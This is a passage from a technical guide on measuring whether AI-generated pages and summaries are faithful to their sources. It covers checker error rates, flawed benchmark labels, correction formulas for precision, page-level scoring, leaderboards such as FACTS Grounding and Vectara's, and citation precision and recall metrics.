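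Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) made *FaithBench* a harder test by choosing summaries on which existing checkers disagreed. The best checker they tried reached 58% balanced accuracy. A year later, Tamber and colleagues reached 68.8% with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, after leaving out the borderline summaries. When they also gave the model the other nine summaries of the same article, with people's notes on the errors in each, it reached 84.0%. This method requires people to have annotated other summaries of the same source, so it suits a fixed benchmark much better than a new page about a bridge.

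### Hard cases

Some claims are only partly supported by the source, so it helps to split them, or to check a summary one sentence at a time. In AggreFact-CNN, one of the 11 datasets, each "claim" is a multi-sentence summary of a news article. Reader A judged each summary as a whole and caught 21 of the 57 unsupported ones, while GauntletScore caught 33. GauntletScore was right about 15 summaries that Reader A got wrong, eight of them because it checked each sentence separately and found one wrong detail.

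The same strictness leads to wrong rejections when the page paraphrases its source. On AggreFact-XSum, a dataset of heavily reworded one-sentence summaries, GauntletScore accepted only 65% of the supported summaries and Reader A accepted 77%. A paraphrase can also depend on background knowledge. Seo and colleagues cite a football report in which a checker has to know that "United" and "the Red Devils" are the same team. A person who doesn't know this could reasonably reject the claim.

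Other claims need evidence from more than one passage. Suppose page A states that the corroded bearings need replacing before the next inspection. One passage in the inspection report gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for replacing the bearings, and another gives May 2027 as the date of the next inspection. Neither passage supports the claim alone. Seo and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck performed much worse than OpenAI's o1 on two datasets that require this kind of reasoning. Training a small model on artificial multi-step examples reduced this weakness without hurting its results elsewhere.

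Passages can also contradict one another, which is common when the source is a set of web pages. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) handles this by calculating a probability for each claim from all the passages together. In the paper's example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and a second contradicts it with probability 0.9. The claim's overall probability is 0.32, so the program rejects it. A third passage is then added that has no bearing on the claim itself but contradicts the second passage. This weakens the evidence against the claim and raises the claim's probability to 0.59.

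Calculations can lead a checker to reject supported claims or accept unsupported ones. "Half of the bearings have corroded" follows from "two of the four bearings have corroded", though the sentences share no number. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source, and in the test this rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. Whether a source that gives 1000.3 supports a claim that rounds it to 1000 depends on how exact the reader needs the figure to be.

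Accuracy also falls as the source gets longer. Reader A scored 80.2% on sources of under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more, and GauntletScore fell from 81.0% to 77.4%. Part of the drop may come from the mix of datasets, which differs between the length groups. The longest group starts at 800 words, only about two printed pages, and the middle half of FaithBench's passages are 106 to 380 words long. We therefore can't infer much from these tests about how a checker would do on a 200-page inspection report.

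With a source that long, an evaluator usually has to search for passages first. If the search misses the paragraph about the bearings, even a perfect comparison gives the wrong verdict. LLM-AggreFact supplies the evidence with each claim, so its scores don't reflect this kind of error. Software faults can also cause evidence to go missing. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a research assistant that groups can run on their own computers, checks each answer against the passages that the assistant's search tools returned. An early version of the program that collected these passages used an outdated list that left out two of the tools. It is worth searching again in different words before counting a claim as unsupported.

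### Human and model judges at TREC 2024

The figures so far are based on the assumption that human labels are correct. A large study of the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives reason to doubt this. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on answers from 45 submitted systems to questions on 36 topics. Each answer cited passages for its sentences. A judge read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then rated the support as full, partial or none.

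On 22 topics, NIST's judges worked from scratch and made 6,742 judgments. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's verdict first and could change it, which gave another 4,165, for about 11,000 in total. The table shows the share of each verdict:

| Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from scratch | 41% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, same pairs | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| People, editing GPT-4o's verdicts | 44% | 26% | 31% |
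| GPT-4o, same pairs | 49% | 32% | 19% |

The person and GPT-4o gave exactly the same verdict on 56% of the pairs judged from scratch. With these shares, they would have matched on about 34% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is about 0.34.

People agreed exactly with the model 72% of the time when they edited its verdicts. This does not show that editing makes the labels more accurate, because people may have left plausible verdicts alone, and the topics differed between the two conditions. The choice of judge mattered less when ranking systems. Rankings from people and from GPT-4o correlated at over 0.79 (Kendall's tau) in both conditions, though GPT-4o tended to give higher scores.

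Thakur and colleagues then drew about 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 pairs in all, and had another person judge them from scratch without the earlier verdicts. This person sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first judge:

| Original condition | Match with GPT-4o | Match with first judge | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with first judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
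| Editing | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Kappa is low partly because the new judge saw only pairs on which GPT-4o and the first judge had disagreed, and so could agree with at most one of them. For the same reason, these figures are not overall accuracies. If we assume that the new judge was always right, and that the first two were right whenever they agreed, then on the topics judged from scratch GPT-4o was right on roughly 78% of all pairs and the first judge on roughly 70%. Both assumptions are generous, and the new judge was only one person.

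People and GPT-4o made different kinds of mistakes. People overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seem to have relied on what they already knew. One human judge found no support for the sentence that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, though the passage gives both ages. GPT-4o confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and sometimes ignored the end of a sentence. It also labelled passages as "partial support" when they shared only a theme with the sentence.

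A second language model is not a good check on the first one's judgments. When Llama 3.1 judged the 537 pairs, its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 for the from-scratch topics and 0.46 for the others, far higher than the human judge's kappa with GPT-4o. Both models labeled about half of the pairs as partial support, while the new human judge labeled half of them as full support. Models seem to share tendencies, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

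### Errors in the labels that checkers are tested on

The benchmark labels have similar problems. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They had four language models judge every claim, then used three more model-run checks to select cases where a model disagreed with the label and its reasoning looked sound. People reviewed the 344 selected cases and found that the original label was wrong in 117, the claim was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in 68. So at least 6.7% of the 1,749 labels were wrong, and another 9.1% of the claims were ambiguous.

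Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine checkers. This result warrants some caution because four models were used to select which labels people reviewed. Any error the models shared with the original annotators would have gone unnoticed, so the corrections could only move the labels towards the models' outputs. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but similar models may still have benefited.

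By these numbers, a perfect checker would score about 89%, because it would disagree with the 6.7% of labels that are wrong and match perhaps half of the ambiguous ones. The leading checkers score around 79%, so their disagreements with the labels probably come from both bad labels and real mistakes. The true limit on LLM-AggreFact may be lower than 89%, because Seo and colleagues had already discarded about 42% of the statements they collected, judging them too vague to check.

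Labels for whole summaries can also be too lenient. A summary should count as faithful only if every sentence is, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators accept a summary when most of it is right. They had five language models judge each sentence in four benchmarks. On two, the human label for the whole summary followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the worst verdict, whichever model did the judging. The other two gave mixed results. A person then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries labelled faithful and confirmed 61 as unfaithful, so a checker that catches these errors is wrongly marked down.

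Human labels are still the best standard available, but a label from one hurried reader is a poor one. Labels are more trustworthy when two people judge each claim separately, without seeing a model's verdict, and mark the passage they relied on. Even experts need a chance to discuss their labels. Bao and colleagues found that their annotators' first-round agreement could be as low as zero but rose greatly after discussion. Claims that remain in dispute should go in a separate category.

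### How checker errors change the precision score

Suppose a system writes pages containing 2,000 claims, and the sources support 1,900 of them, so true precision is 0.95. Suppose also that the checker accepts 95% of supported claims and rejects 80% of unsupported ones, which is better than any checker on the leaderboard does on average.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 1,805 | 95 | 1,900 |
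| Unsupported claims | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 1,825 | 175 | 2,000 |

The checker reports a precision of 1,825/2,000, or 0.9125. Of its 175 flags, 95 (54%) are false alarms. Supported claims are so common that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more flags than the real errors do.

The average error rates on LLM-AggreFact distort the score much more. The same pages would get a precision of 0.79 with GauntletScore's rates, and about four in five flags would be false alarms. They would get 0.86 with Reader A's rates, a difference due entirely to the choice of checker.

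On poor pages, the checker overestimates precision instead. With the checker in the table, a system with a true precision of 0.50 gets 0.575, because the checker wrongly accepts more claims than it wrongly rejects. The two kinds of error cancel at a true precision of 0.80. As a result, the gap between the good system and the poor one shrinks from 0.45 to about 0.34.

### Correcting for checker error

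Let T be the true precision, O the observed one, a the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and r the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The observed score is made up of supported claims correctly accepted and unsupported claims wrongly accepted:

O = aT + (1 − r)(1 − T)

Solving for T, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

T = (O + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

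In the example, T = (0.9125 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.7125/0.75 = 0.95. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges, with a and r estimated from a sample of claims that people have also labelled.

Because those estimates are uncertain, so is the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

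[O(1 − O)/n + (1 − T)² r(1 − r)/m₀ + T² a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + r − 1)²

where n is the number of claims checked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims in the human-labelled sample. Suppose that people label 200 randomly chosen claims, of which 190 turn out to be supported. The corrected precision is then 0.95, give or take about 0.05. But if the evaluator ignored the checker and simply counted the supported claims among those 200, the margin would be about 0.03. At high precision, a modest human sample can be worth more than the correction. Lee and colleagues work out the conditions under which each approach is the more exact.

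The correction is worthwhile when an evaluator measures a and r once and uses them for many systems. Reusing them assumes that the error rates stay the same, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on this assumption when it uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewer comments on a scientific paper make the same point. People labelled 164 pairs of comments, and the correction was then applied to 65,704 pairs.

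The assumption is doubtful for faithfulness checkers. GauntletScore rejected 58% of the unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN and 93% of those in WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences. *MuninAI* tested a small version of MiniCheck on three tasks using AUROC, which measures how well a checker's scores separate supported from unsupported text. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MiniCheck scored 0.95 on answers to questions but only about 0.71 and 0.72 on the other two tasks. An evaluator who scores medical summaries should therefore measure the error rates on medical summaries, preferably ones written by the systems being compared. The labelled sample doesn't need to have the same share of supported claims as the pages, since the formula allows for a difference.

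The formula is also unreliable when the checker is weak. If a + r is close to 1, the checker accepts supported and unsupported claims at nearly the same rate, and dividing by a number near zero turns small errors into large ones. The formula doesn't suit a single short page either. If the checker accepted all eight claims on a page, the formula would give a precision of 1.07, which is above the maximum of 1.

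Even a good correction changes only the score, not the verdicts on individual claims. An editor still has to read the 175 flagged claims to find the 80 real errors. This is much less work than reading all 2,000 claims, but it misses the 20 errors that the checker accepted.

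## Turning claim verdicts into a score for a page

Once the checker has judged the claims, the evaluator has to turn the verdicts into a number. There are four common ways to do this:

- Claim average: pool the claims from all pages and take the share that the source supports.
- Page average: calculate precision for each page, then average the results, as FActScore does.
- Error count: count the contradicted and unsupported claims per page.
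- All-or-nothing: pass a page only if the source supports every claim, and report the share of pages that pass.

Take the two pages from the bridge example. The source supports six of page A's eight claims and both of page B's.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim average | (6 + 2) / (8 + 2) | 0.80 |
| Page average | (0.75 + 1.00) / 2 | 0.875 |
| Errors per page | (2 + 0) / 2 | 1.0 |
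| All-or-nothing | 1 of 2 pages | 0.50 |

The claim average gives long pages more weight, while the page average gives page B's two claims as much weight as page A's eight. Adding trivial correct claims can't improve an error count, but longer pages tend to have more errors, so the count is hard to interpret without the page length. All-or-nothing scoring suits an editor who wants to know how many pages could be published without correction, but it doesn't show how bad the other pages are.

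### Why long pages are rarely free of error

If each claim is right with probability p and errors are independent, a page of n claims has no errors with probability pⁿ. A system with a precision of 98% would produce an error-free page of 50 claims with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

| Precision per claim | 10 claims | 50 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
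| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

For nine out of ten 50-claim pages to be clean, the system would have to be right on 99.8% of its claims.

Real errors tend to cluster, which changes how many pages are free of errors. Suppose a system writes 100 pages of 50 claims each, and 100 of the 5,000 claims are wrong. Precision is 0.98 and there is an average of one error per page, wherever the errors fall. But the number of pages without errors is zero if every page has exactly one, about 36 if the errors fall at random, and 90 if ten pages have ten errors each. Most editors would prefer the last case, but they couldn't identify it from the averages or the error count.

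Checker mistakes add up in the same way. If a checker accepts 95% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, a page with 50 claims, all supported, would pass only 8% of the time. An all-or-nothing score built from separate claim verdicts therefore needs a much more accurate checker than an average does, or a person who reviews the flags before a page fails.

### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, applies the all-or-nothing rule to answers based on a supplied document. It has 1,719 tasks, 860 public and 859 private (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). Each task has a document from the web, a request written by a person, and an instruction to use only the document. The requests, in fields such as medicine, law and finance, are for summaries, rewritten documents and answers to questions. The documents can be up to 32,000 tokens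 long (roughly 24,000 words) but average only 2,500 tokens, so the benchmark mostly tests short sources.

In the first phase, language models acting as judges disqualify answers that don't meet the request. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report. The answer says that wind energy is renewable and clean but has "some challenges too". The report supports this, but the answer is too vague to be useful. Disqualified answers count as inaccurate, which stops a model from scoring well by saying almost nothing. The filter in version 1 was lenient, because an answer failed only if all three judges rejected it, and it lowered scores by 1 to 5 percentage points.

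In the second phase, each judge compares the answer with the document and marks the answer accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. A judge's score for a model is the share of the model's answers that the judge marked accurate, and the final score is the average of the judges' scores.

Google uses several judges because models tend to favour their own writing. In version 1, the judges rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average. The judges also differed in strictness. On the public tasks, before disqualifications, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 85.8% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers, while GPT-4o passed 67.2%.

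The wording of the judges' instructions mattered too. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts on 402 answers that people had labelled. When the prompt asked for a single verdict on the whole answer, the three judges accepted between 73% and 95% of the answers that people had marked inaccurate. With the best prompt for each judge, they accepted between 32% and 56%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, that prompt told the judge to label each sentence before giving an all-or-nothing verdict on the answer.

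Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2 on 9 December 2025. The tasks and the two phases stayed the same, as Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, explain. Two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they work from a revised prompt. Because the judges changed, the scores are not comparable with those of version 1, where the best model reached 83.6%. These are some of the version 2 scores at launch:

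| Model | Answers judged accurate (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | ±2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | ±2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | ±2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | ±3.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | ±2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | ±2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 | ±2.2 |

By March 2026 GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows benchmark results. Developers have since replaced these models. Newer models do not always score higher on this test. Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5.

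If a typical answer had 20 claims and errors were independent, a model could score 76% with 98.6% of its claims supported, so a score of 76% does not mean that 24% of the claims are wrong.

The judges also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, about 79% of which people considered accurate. The published precision and recall figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 77% of the answers and GPT-5 passed 64%, for an average of 70%. The leaderboard scores may therefore be several points too low for answers like these. Gemini 2.5 Flash's total is close to the human one, but it rejected 17% of the answers people considered accurate and accepted about half of those they considered inaccurate. The 95% intervals in the table don't account for these errors or for any preference the two judges have for their own answers. Either could change the ranking,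 since less than one point separates second place from fourth.

### Vectara's summarization leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs another well-known page-level test. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, in fields including law, medicine, sport and technology. Vectara instructs the model to use only the article and to keep the summary under 20% of the article's length. Vectara's own checker, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that do.

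This resembles all-or-nothing scoring because each summary passes or fails as a whole. But HHEM produces one score for the entire summary, so one wrong date in an otherwise accurate summary may not bring the score below 0.5.

The two leaderboards treat refusals differently. Vectara's prompt lets a model decline if the text is unreadable or insufficient, and refusals are left out of the hallucination rate. Because a model could then look better by declining the hard articles, Vectara also publishes an answer rate. Suppose a model declines 5 articles out of 100 and hallucinates in 5 of the other 95. Its hallucination rate is 5/95, or 5.3%. FACTS Grounding counts answers that ignore the request as failures. If refusals were counted the same way, the model's failure rate would be 10%. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time, which limits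 the problem but does not remove it.

When Vectara launched the current version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, so about 86% of its summaries passed, compared with 69% of its answers on FACTS Grounding. The two tests use different tasks, length limits and checkers, so both figures can be right.

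Vectara sells HHEM, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending HHEM and a correction tool. It therefore has a commercial reason to present hallucination as a serious problem and HHEM as the way to detect it, though no obvious reason to favour one model over another. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts. The ranking is useful for a first comparison, but anyone choosing a model for important work should repeat the test with their own documents and a different checker.

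### Which claims to count in the denominator

A precision score also depends on how the evaluator treats claims that the evidence can't settle. LLMpedia is a collection of about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles that three families of language models wrote from memory. It does not measure faithfulness, because the models had no source documents, but it clearly shows how the treatment of unsettled claims changes the score.

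Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, drew 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles at random and found Wikipedia pages for 567 of the subjects. They compared claims from those articles with Wikipedia. On average it supported 68.4%, refuted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. They report two scores:

precision = supported / (supported + refuted)

true rate = supported / all claims checked

Precision was 97.1% and the true rate was 68.4%. Both scores use the same verdicts on the same articles, and the difference of almost 29 percentage points comes from whether the undecided claims are counted.

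Saeed and Razniewski calculate precision for each article before averaging, so they report 97.1% rather than the 98.3% given by dividing 68.4 by 68.4 + 1.2. Suppose one article has ten supported claims and another has one supported, one refuted and eight undecided. Their precisions are 100% and 50%, because the undecided claims are left out of the denominator and the one refuted claim therefore halves the second article's precision. The average over the two articles is 75%, while pooling their claims gives 11/12, or 92%.

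The second LLMpedia paper, *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), describes a website where readers can inspect individual verdicts. It shows an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and refuted none, so precision was 100% and the true rate was 40%. When the evidence came from selected websites instead, five of the six undecided claims became supported.

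That does not mean that most undecided claims are true. GPT-5-mini's articles started from one subject, and each article suggested further ones. The share of undecided claims rose from 4% one step from the start to 43% six steps away, while the refuted share never rose above 2%. The first paper treats the undecided claims as knowledge that Wikipedia can't confirm. The second is rightly more cautious, allowing that they could also be plausible inventions and that the evidence can't distinguish the two.

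When a system writes from a fixed source, there is much less reason to exclude such claims. Removing the claim about 9,000 vehicles would raise page A's precision from 6/8 to 6/7, or 0.86, and reward the system for an addition that the inspection report does not support. An evaluator can reasonably exclude a claim when they could not open its source, for example because a web page has disappeared, but should then report the number of excluded claims next to the score.

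### Should contradictions cost more than unsupported additions?

Ordinary precision treats page A's wrong inspection date and its unsupported traffic figure as equally bad. An evaluator could give them different weights:

score = 1 − (w₁ × contradicted + w₂ × unsupported) / all claims

If both weights are 1, the score is ordinary precision, which is 0.75 for page A. If an unsupported claim counts half as much as a contradicted one, the score rises to 1 − 1.5/8, or 0.81.

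Contradictions arguably deserve a higher penalty because the source shows them to be wrong, while an unsupported addition may be true. On the other hand, the official can correct the date from the inspection report but can't check the traffic figure there. An addition can also do more damage. If the source gave no weight limit and the page said the bridge was safe for 40-tonne lorries, that claim would be unsupported, not contradicted, but much more dangerous than a wrong opening year.

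The weights should therefore depend mainly on what could happen if the reader believed the claim. For the bridge, an evaluator could decide that errors about the weight limit or the repair deadline are serious and that errors about its history are minor. The evaluator should set the weights before seeing any results, because they can decide which system ranks higher. For example, if one eight-claim page has two contradicted claims and another has three unsupported ones, the pages score 0.75 and 0.63 with equal weights. If unsupported claims count half as much as contradicted ones, the pages score 0.75 and 0.81, and the second page ranks higher. Publishing the number of errors of each kind lets readers apply their own weights.

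The FACTS benchmarks differ on this. FACTS Grounding fails an answer for either kind of error. FACTS Multimodal, a related test with questions about images, checks for contradictions with a human-written list of facts, with common knowledge or with the image, so a harmless addition can pass. Neither test takes into account how serious an error is. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model's description of a mural included all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white on the mural, when the signature is in black below the mural. For most purposes it would make more sense to fail a page only for errors above an agreed level of seriousness, and to count minor errors separately.

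### Errors that appear only on the whole page

A page can mislead readers even if the source supports every claim on it. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages on two people with that name, a swimmer and an American football figure. The model described one man who was born in 1936, like the swimmer, and died in 1970, like the football figure. No such man existed, but a checker that takes one claim at a time finds support for each, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

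Their alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group's claims against that page only:

D-FActScore = (claims supported by their own group's page) / (all claims)

If the best match is the swimmer, the claim about a death in 1970 fails. A biography can still cover two people with the same name without lowering its score, as long as readers can tell them apart.

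Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and gave the models five Wikipedia passages for each name. They had people calculate D-FActScores for some of the models. Where the models mixed people up, the D-FActScores were 8% to 16% lower than the FActScores. One biography that combined three men called John Hemming had a FActScore of 100% but a D-FActScore of 71%. These models are from 2023, and newer ones may well make the mistake less often. But claim-by-claim scoring still has this weakness for any source that covers similar things. If one inspection report covered two bridges, a page could attribute the condition of one and the weight limit of the other to the same bridge without lowering its score.

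Splitting can lose the order of events as well as their causes. If a page says the council lowered the weight limit before the inspection, but the inspection came first, separate claims about the two events both pass. To catch the error, the checker has to extract the order or the cause as its own claim, such as "The council lowered the limit before the inspection".

Misleading emphasis is harder to turn into a claim. A page could spend five paragraphs on the bridge's history, mention the cracked girder in half a sentence, and still have perfect precision. LLMpedia provides some evidence that claim-level scores change little with emphasis. Saeed and Razniewski had models write about the same topics in left-leaning, conservative and neutral personas. On Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used 5.6 more words per thousand from a list that included "exploitation"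 and "plunder" than the conservative ones. The conservative articles used more development language. Yet for any one model and topic, precision differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points between personas. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that an article can have high precision and still be unbalanced.

Someone therefore also has to read the whole page against the source, looking for mixed-up people or objects, wrong sequences and poor balance. This reading can't replace the claim check, because in the FACTS tests, judges who gave one verdict on a whole answer missed most of the inaccurate answers.

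### Checking only some of the claims

Checking every claim can be expensive, so evaluators often check a sample. Saeed and Razniewski took at most ten claims from each article, though GPT-5-mini's articles averaged almost 900 words. Suppose a page has 50 claims and one is wrong. A random sample of ten claims will miss the error 80% of the time. Even if five claims are wrong, the sample will miss all of them 31% of the time. So a sample can't show that a page has no errors, and all-or-nothing scoring requires checking every claim. Saeed and Razniewski warn that a score of 100% covers only the sampled claims.

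In LLMpedia, a language model also chose which claims to extract, so some kinds of claim may be overrepresented. It is safer to list all the claims on the page and sample from the list at random.

Samples are more useful for estimating a system's average precision. If the verdicts are independent, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the precision and n is the number of claims checked. For 2,000 claims and a precision of 0.95, that gives ±1.0 percentage point.

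But claims from the same page are not independent. A model that misreads one table in the source may get every claim based on that table wrong, and one that confuses two people can get a whole paragraph wrong. Verdicts also cluster by page because some subjects are harder than others, and because the checker's search can miss a passage that several claims depend on. Ten claims from one page therefore provide less information about the system than ten claims from ten pages.

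Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of claims checked per page and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same page. The table uses ρ = 0.2 as an illustration, with 2,000 claims in each row:

| Sample | Margin if claims were independent | Margin with ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pages, 1 claim each | ±1.0 | ±1.0 |
| 200 pages, 10 claims each | ±1.0 | ±1.6 |
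| 40 pages, 50 claims each | ±1.0 | ±3.1 |

With a fixed budget, it is usually better to check a few claims on many pages than many claims on a few. An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can estimate the margin by resampling. A program draws whole pages at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, until it has as many pages as the original sample, then recalculates the precision. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The program has to draw whole pages because drawing single claims would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

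## Checking sentences against the sources they cite

When a page has citations, the document that a sentence cites has to support it, even if another source already does. Suppose the council official gives the language model both the inspection report and a traffic survey, and the page cites the survey for the 18-tonne weight limit. An ordinary faithfulness check accepts the claim because the inspection report supports it, but a citation check rejects the citation because the survey contains nothing about weight limits.

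*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, gives examples of faulty citations. One report correctly gave $35 billion as the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys but cited a web page that seems never to have existed. Another cited a real UK government page for the claim that the competition regulator closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the page gives the date as 3 November.

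A report that cites the wrong source for a true claim needs a new reference, while one that makes a false claim needs a correction, so it helps to record the two problems separately. The checker in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, judges the citation using only the cited document and the fact using all the evidence. It is instructed not to use other sources to justify a bad citation.

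### Attributable to identified sources

The citation checks in this section build on a definition from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if the system names passages with it and a typical listener would agree that the statement holds "according to" those passages. The test for FaithLens has the same form, but AIS requires the system to identify the evidence itself.

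The passages don't have to contain the statement word for word. For example, the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out passes because the reader can work out his age from the passage, which gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release month, November 1968. The claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes is harder to judge. The passage gives running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, but a reader also has to know that these films make up the trilogy.

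The definition applies to what a sentence means in its context. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators read the text without the source and decide whether it was clear. The annotators then saw the source and judged whether it supported all the information in the text. Hiding the source at first kept them strict about unclear text, since people tend to use a source they can see to fill in gaps. A sentence failed if its wording was misleading or it left out important context. The annotators did not judge whether the source was true.

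### Citation precision and citation recall

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned this test into two scores:

citation recall = (sentences that their citations fully support) / (sentences that need a citation)

citation precision = (citations that support their sentence) / (all citations)

To measure recall, a person reads all of a sentence's citations together and judges whether they fully support it. To measure precision, the person rates each citation as giving full, partial or no support. A citation that gives full support always counts as correct. One that gives partial support counts only if the citations together fully support the sentence and none does so alone. For example, a sentence might state that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one source for each benefit. Both citations count,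 even though neither source supports the whole sentence, so combining sources this way doesn't lower a system's precision.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated citation recall and precision for a benchmark called ALCE. An entailment model checks whether a sentence's cited passages together support it, and the sentence counts towards recall if they do. A citation counts towards precision if its sentence passes that test and the cited passage either supports the sentence alone or is needed for the passages together to support it.

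The two definitions of precision differ when partial evidence overlaps. Suppose the bridge page states that the north girder has a crack and that two of the four bearings have corroded, and cites three passages from the inspection report:

| Passage | What it supports | Liu and colleagues | ALCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the crack | counts | irrelevant |
| 2 | the corroded bearings | counts | counts |
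| 3 | the crack | counts | irrelevant |

Citation precision is 3/3 by the first definition and 1/3 by the second. ALCE rejects both passages about the crack because the sentence would still be supported if either one were removed, although it would not be supported if both were.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule wrongly penalizes partial support. They used it because the entailment model could not detect partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it. ALCE agreed with human judgments 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision, and about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant were flagged wrongly. Newer language models can identify partial support, though not very reliably, so Liu and colleagues' rule is probably the better choice now.

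Liu and colleagues applied their scores to four search engines that wrote answers in early 2023. On average, citation recall was 51.5% and citation precision was 74.5%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the study still shows that high citation precision doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Bing Chat had the highest citation precision, 89.5%, and the lowest usefulness rating. It often copied from its sources, which makes a citation almost certain to be correct. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution.

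### The TREC formulas

The retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track at TREC tests systems that search for documents and then write answers from them. It gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Thakur and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an answer of three sentences:

| Sentence | Citation | Support | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passage 1 | partial | 0.5 |
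| 2 | passage 2 | full | 1 |
| 3 | none | none | 0 |

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 citations = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 sentences = 0.50

Weighted precision penalizes bad citations. The third sentence has no citation, so it doesn't affect this score. Weighted recall also penalizes missing citations, because it divides by the number of sentences.

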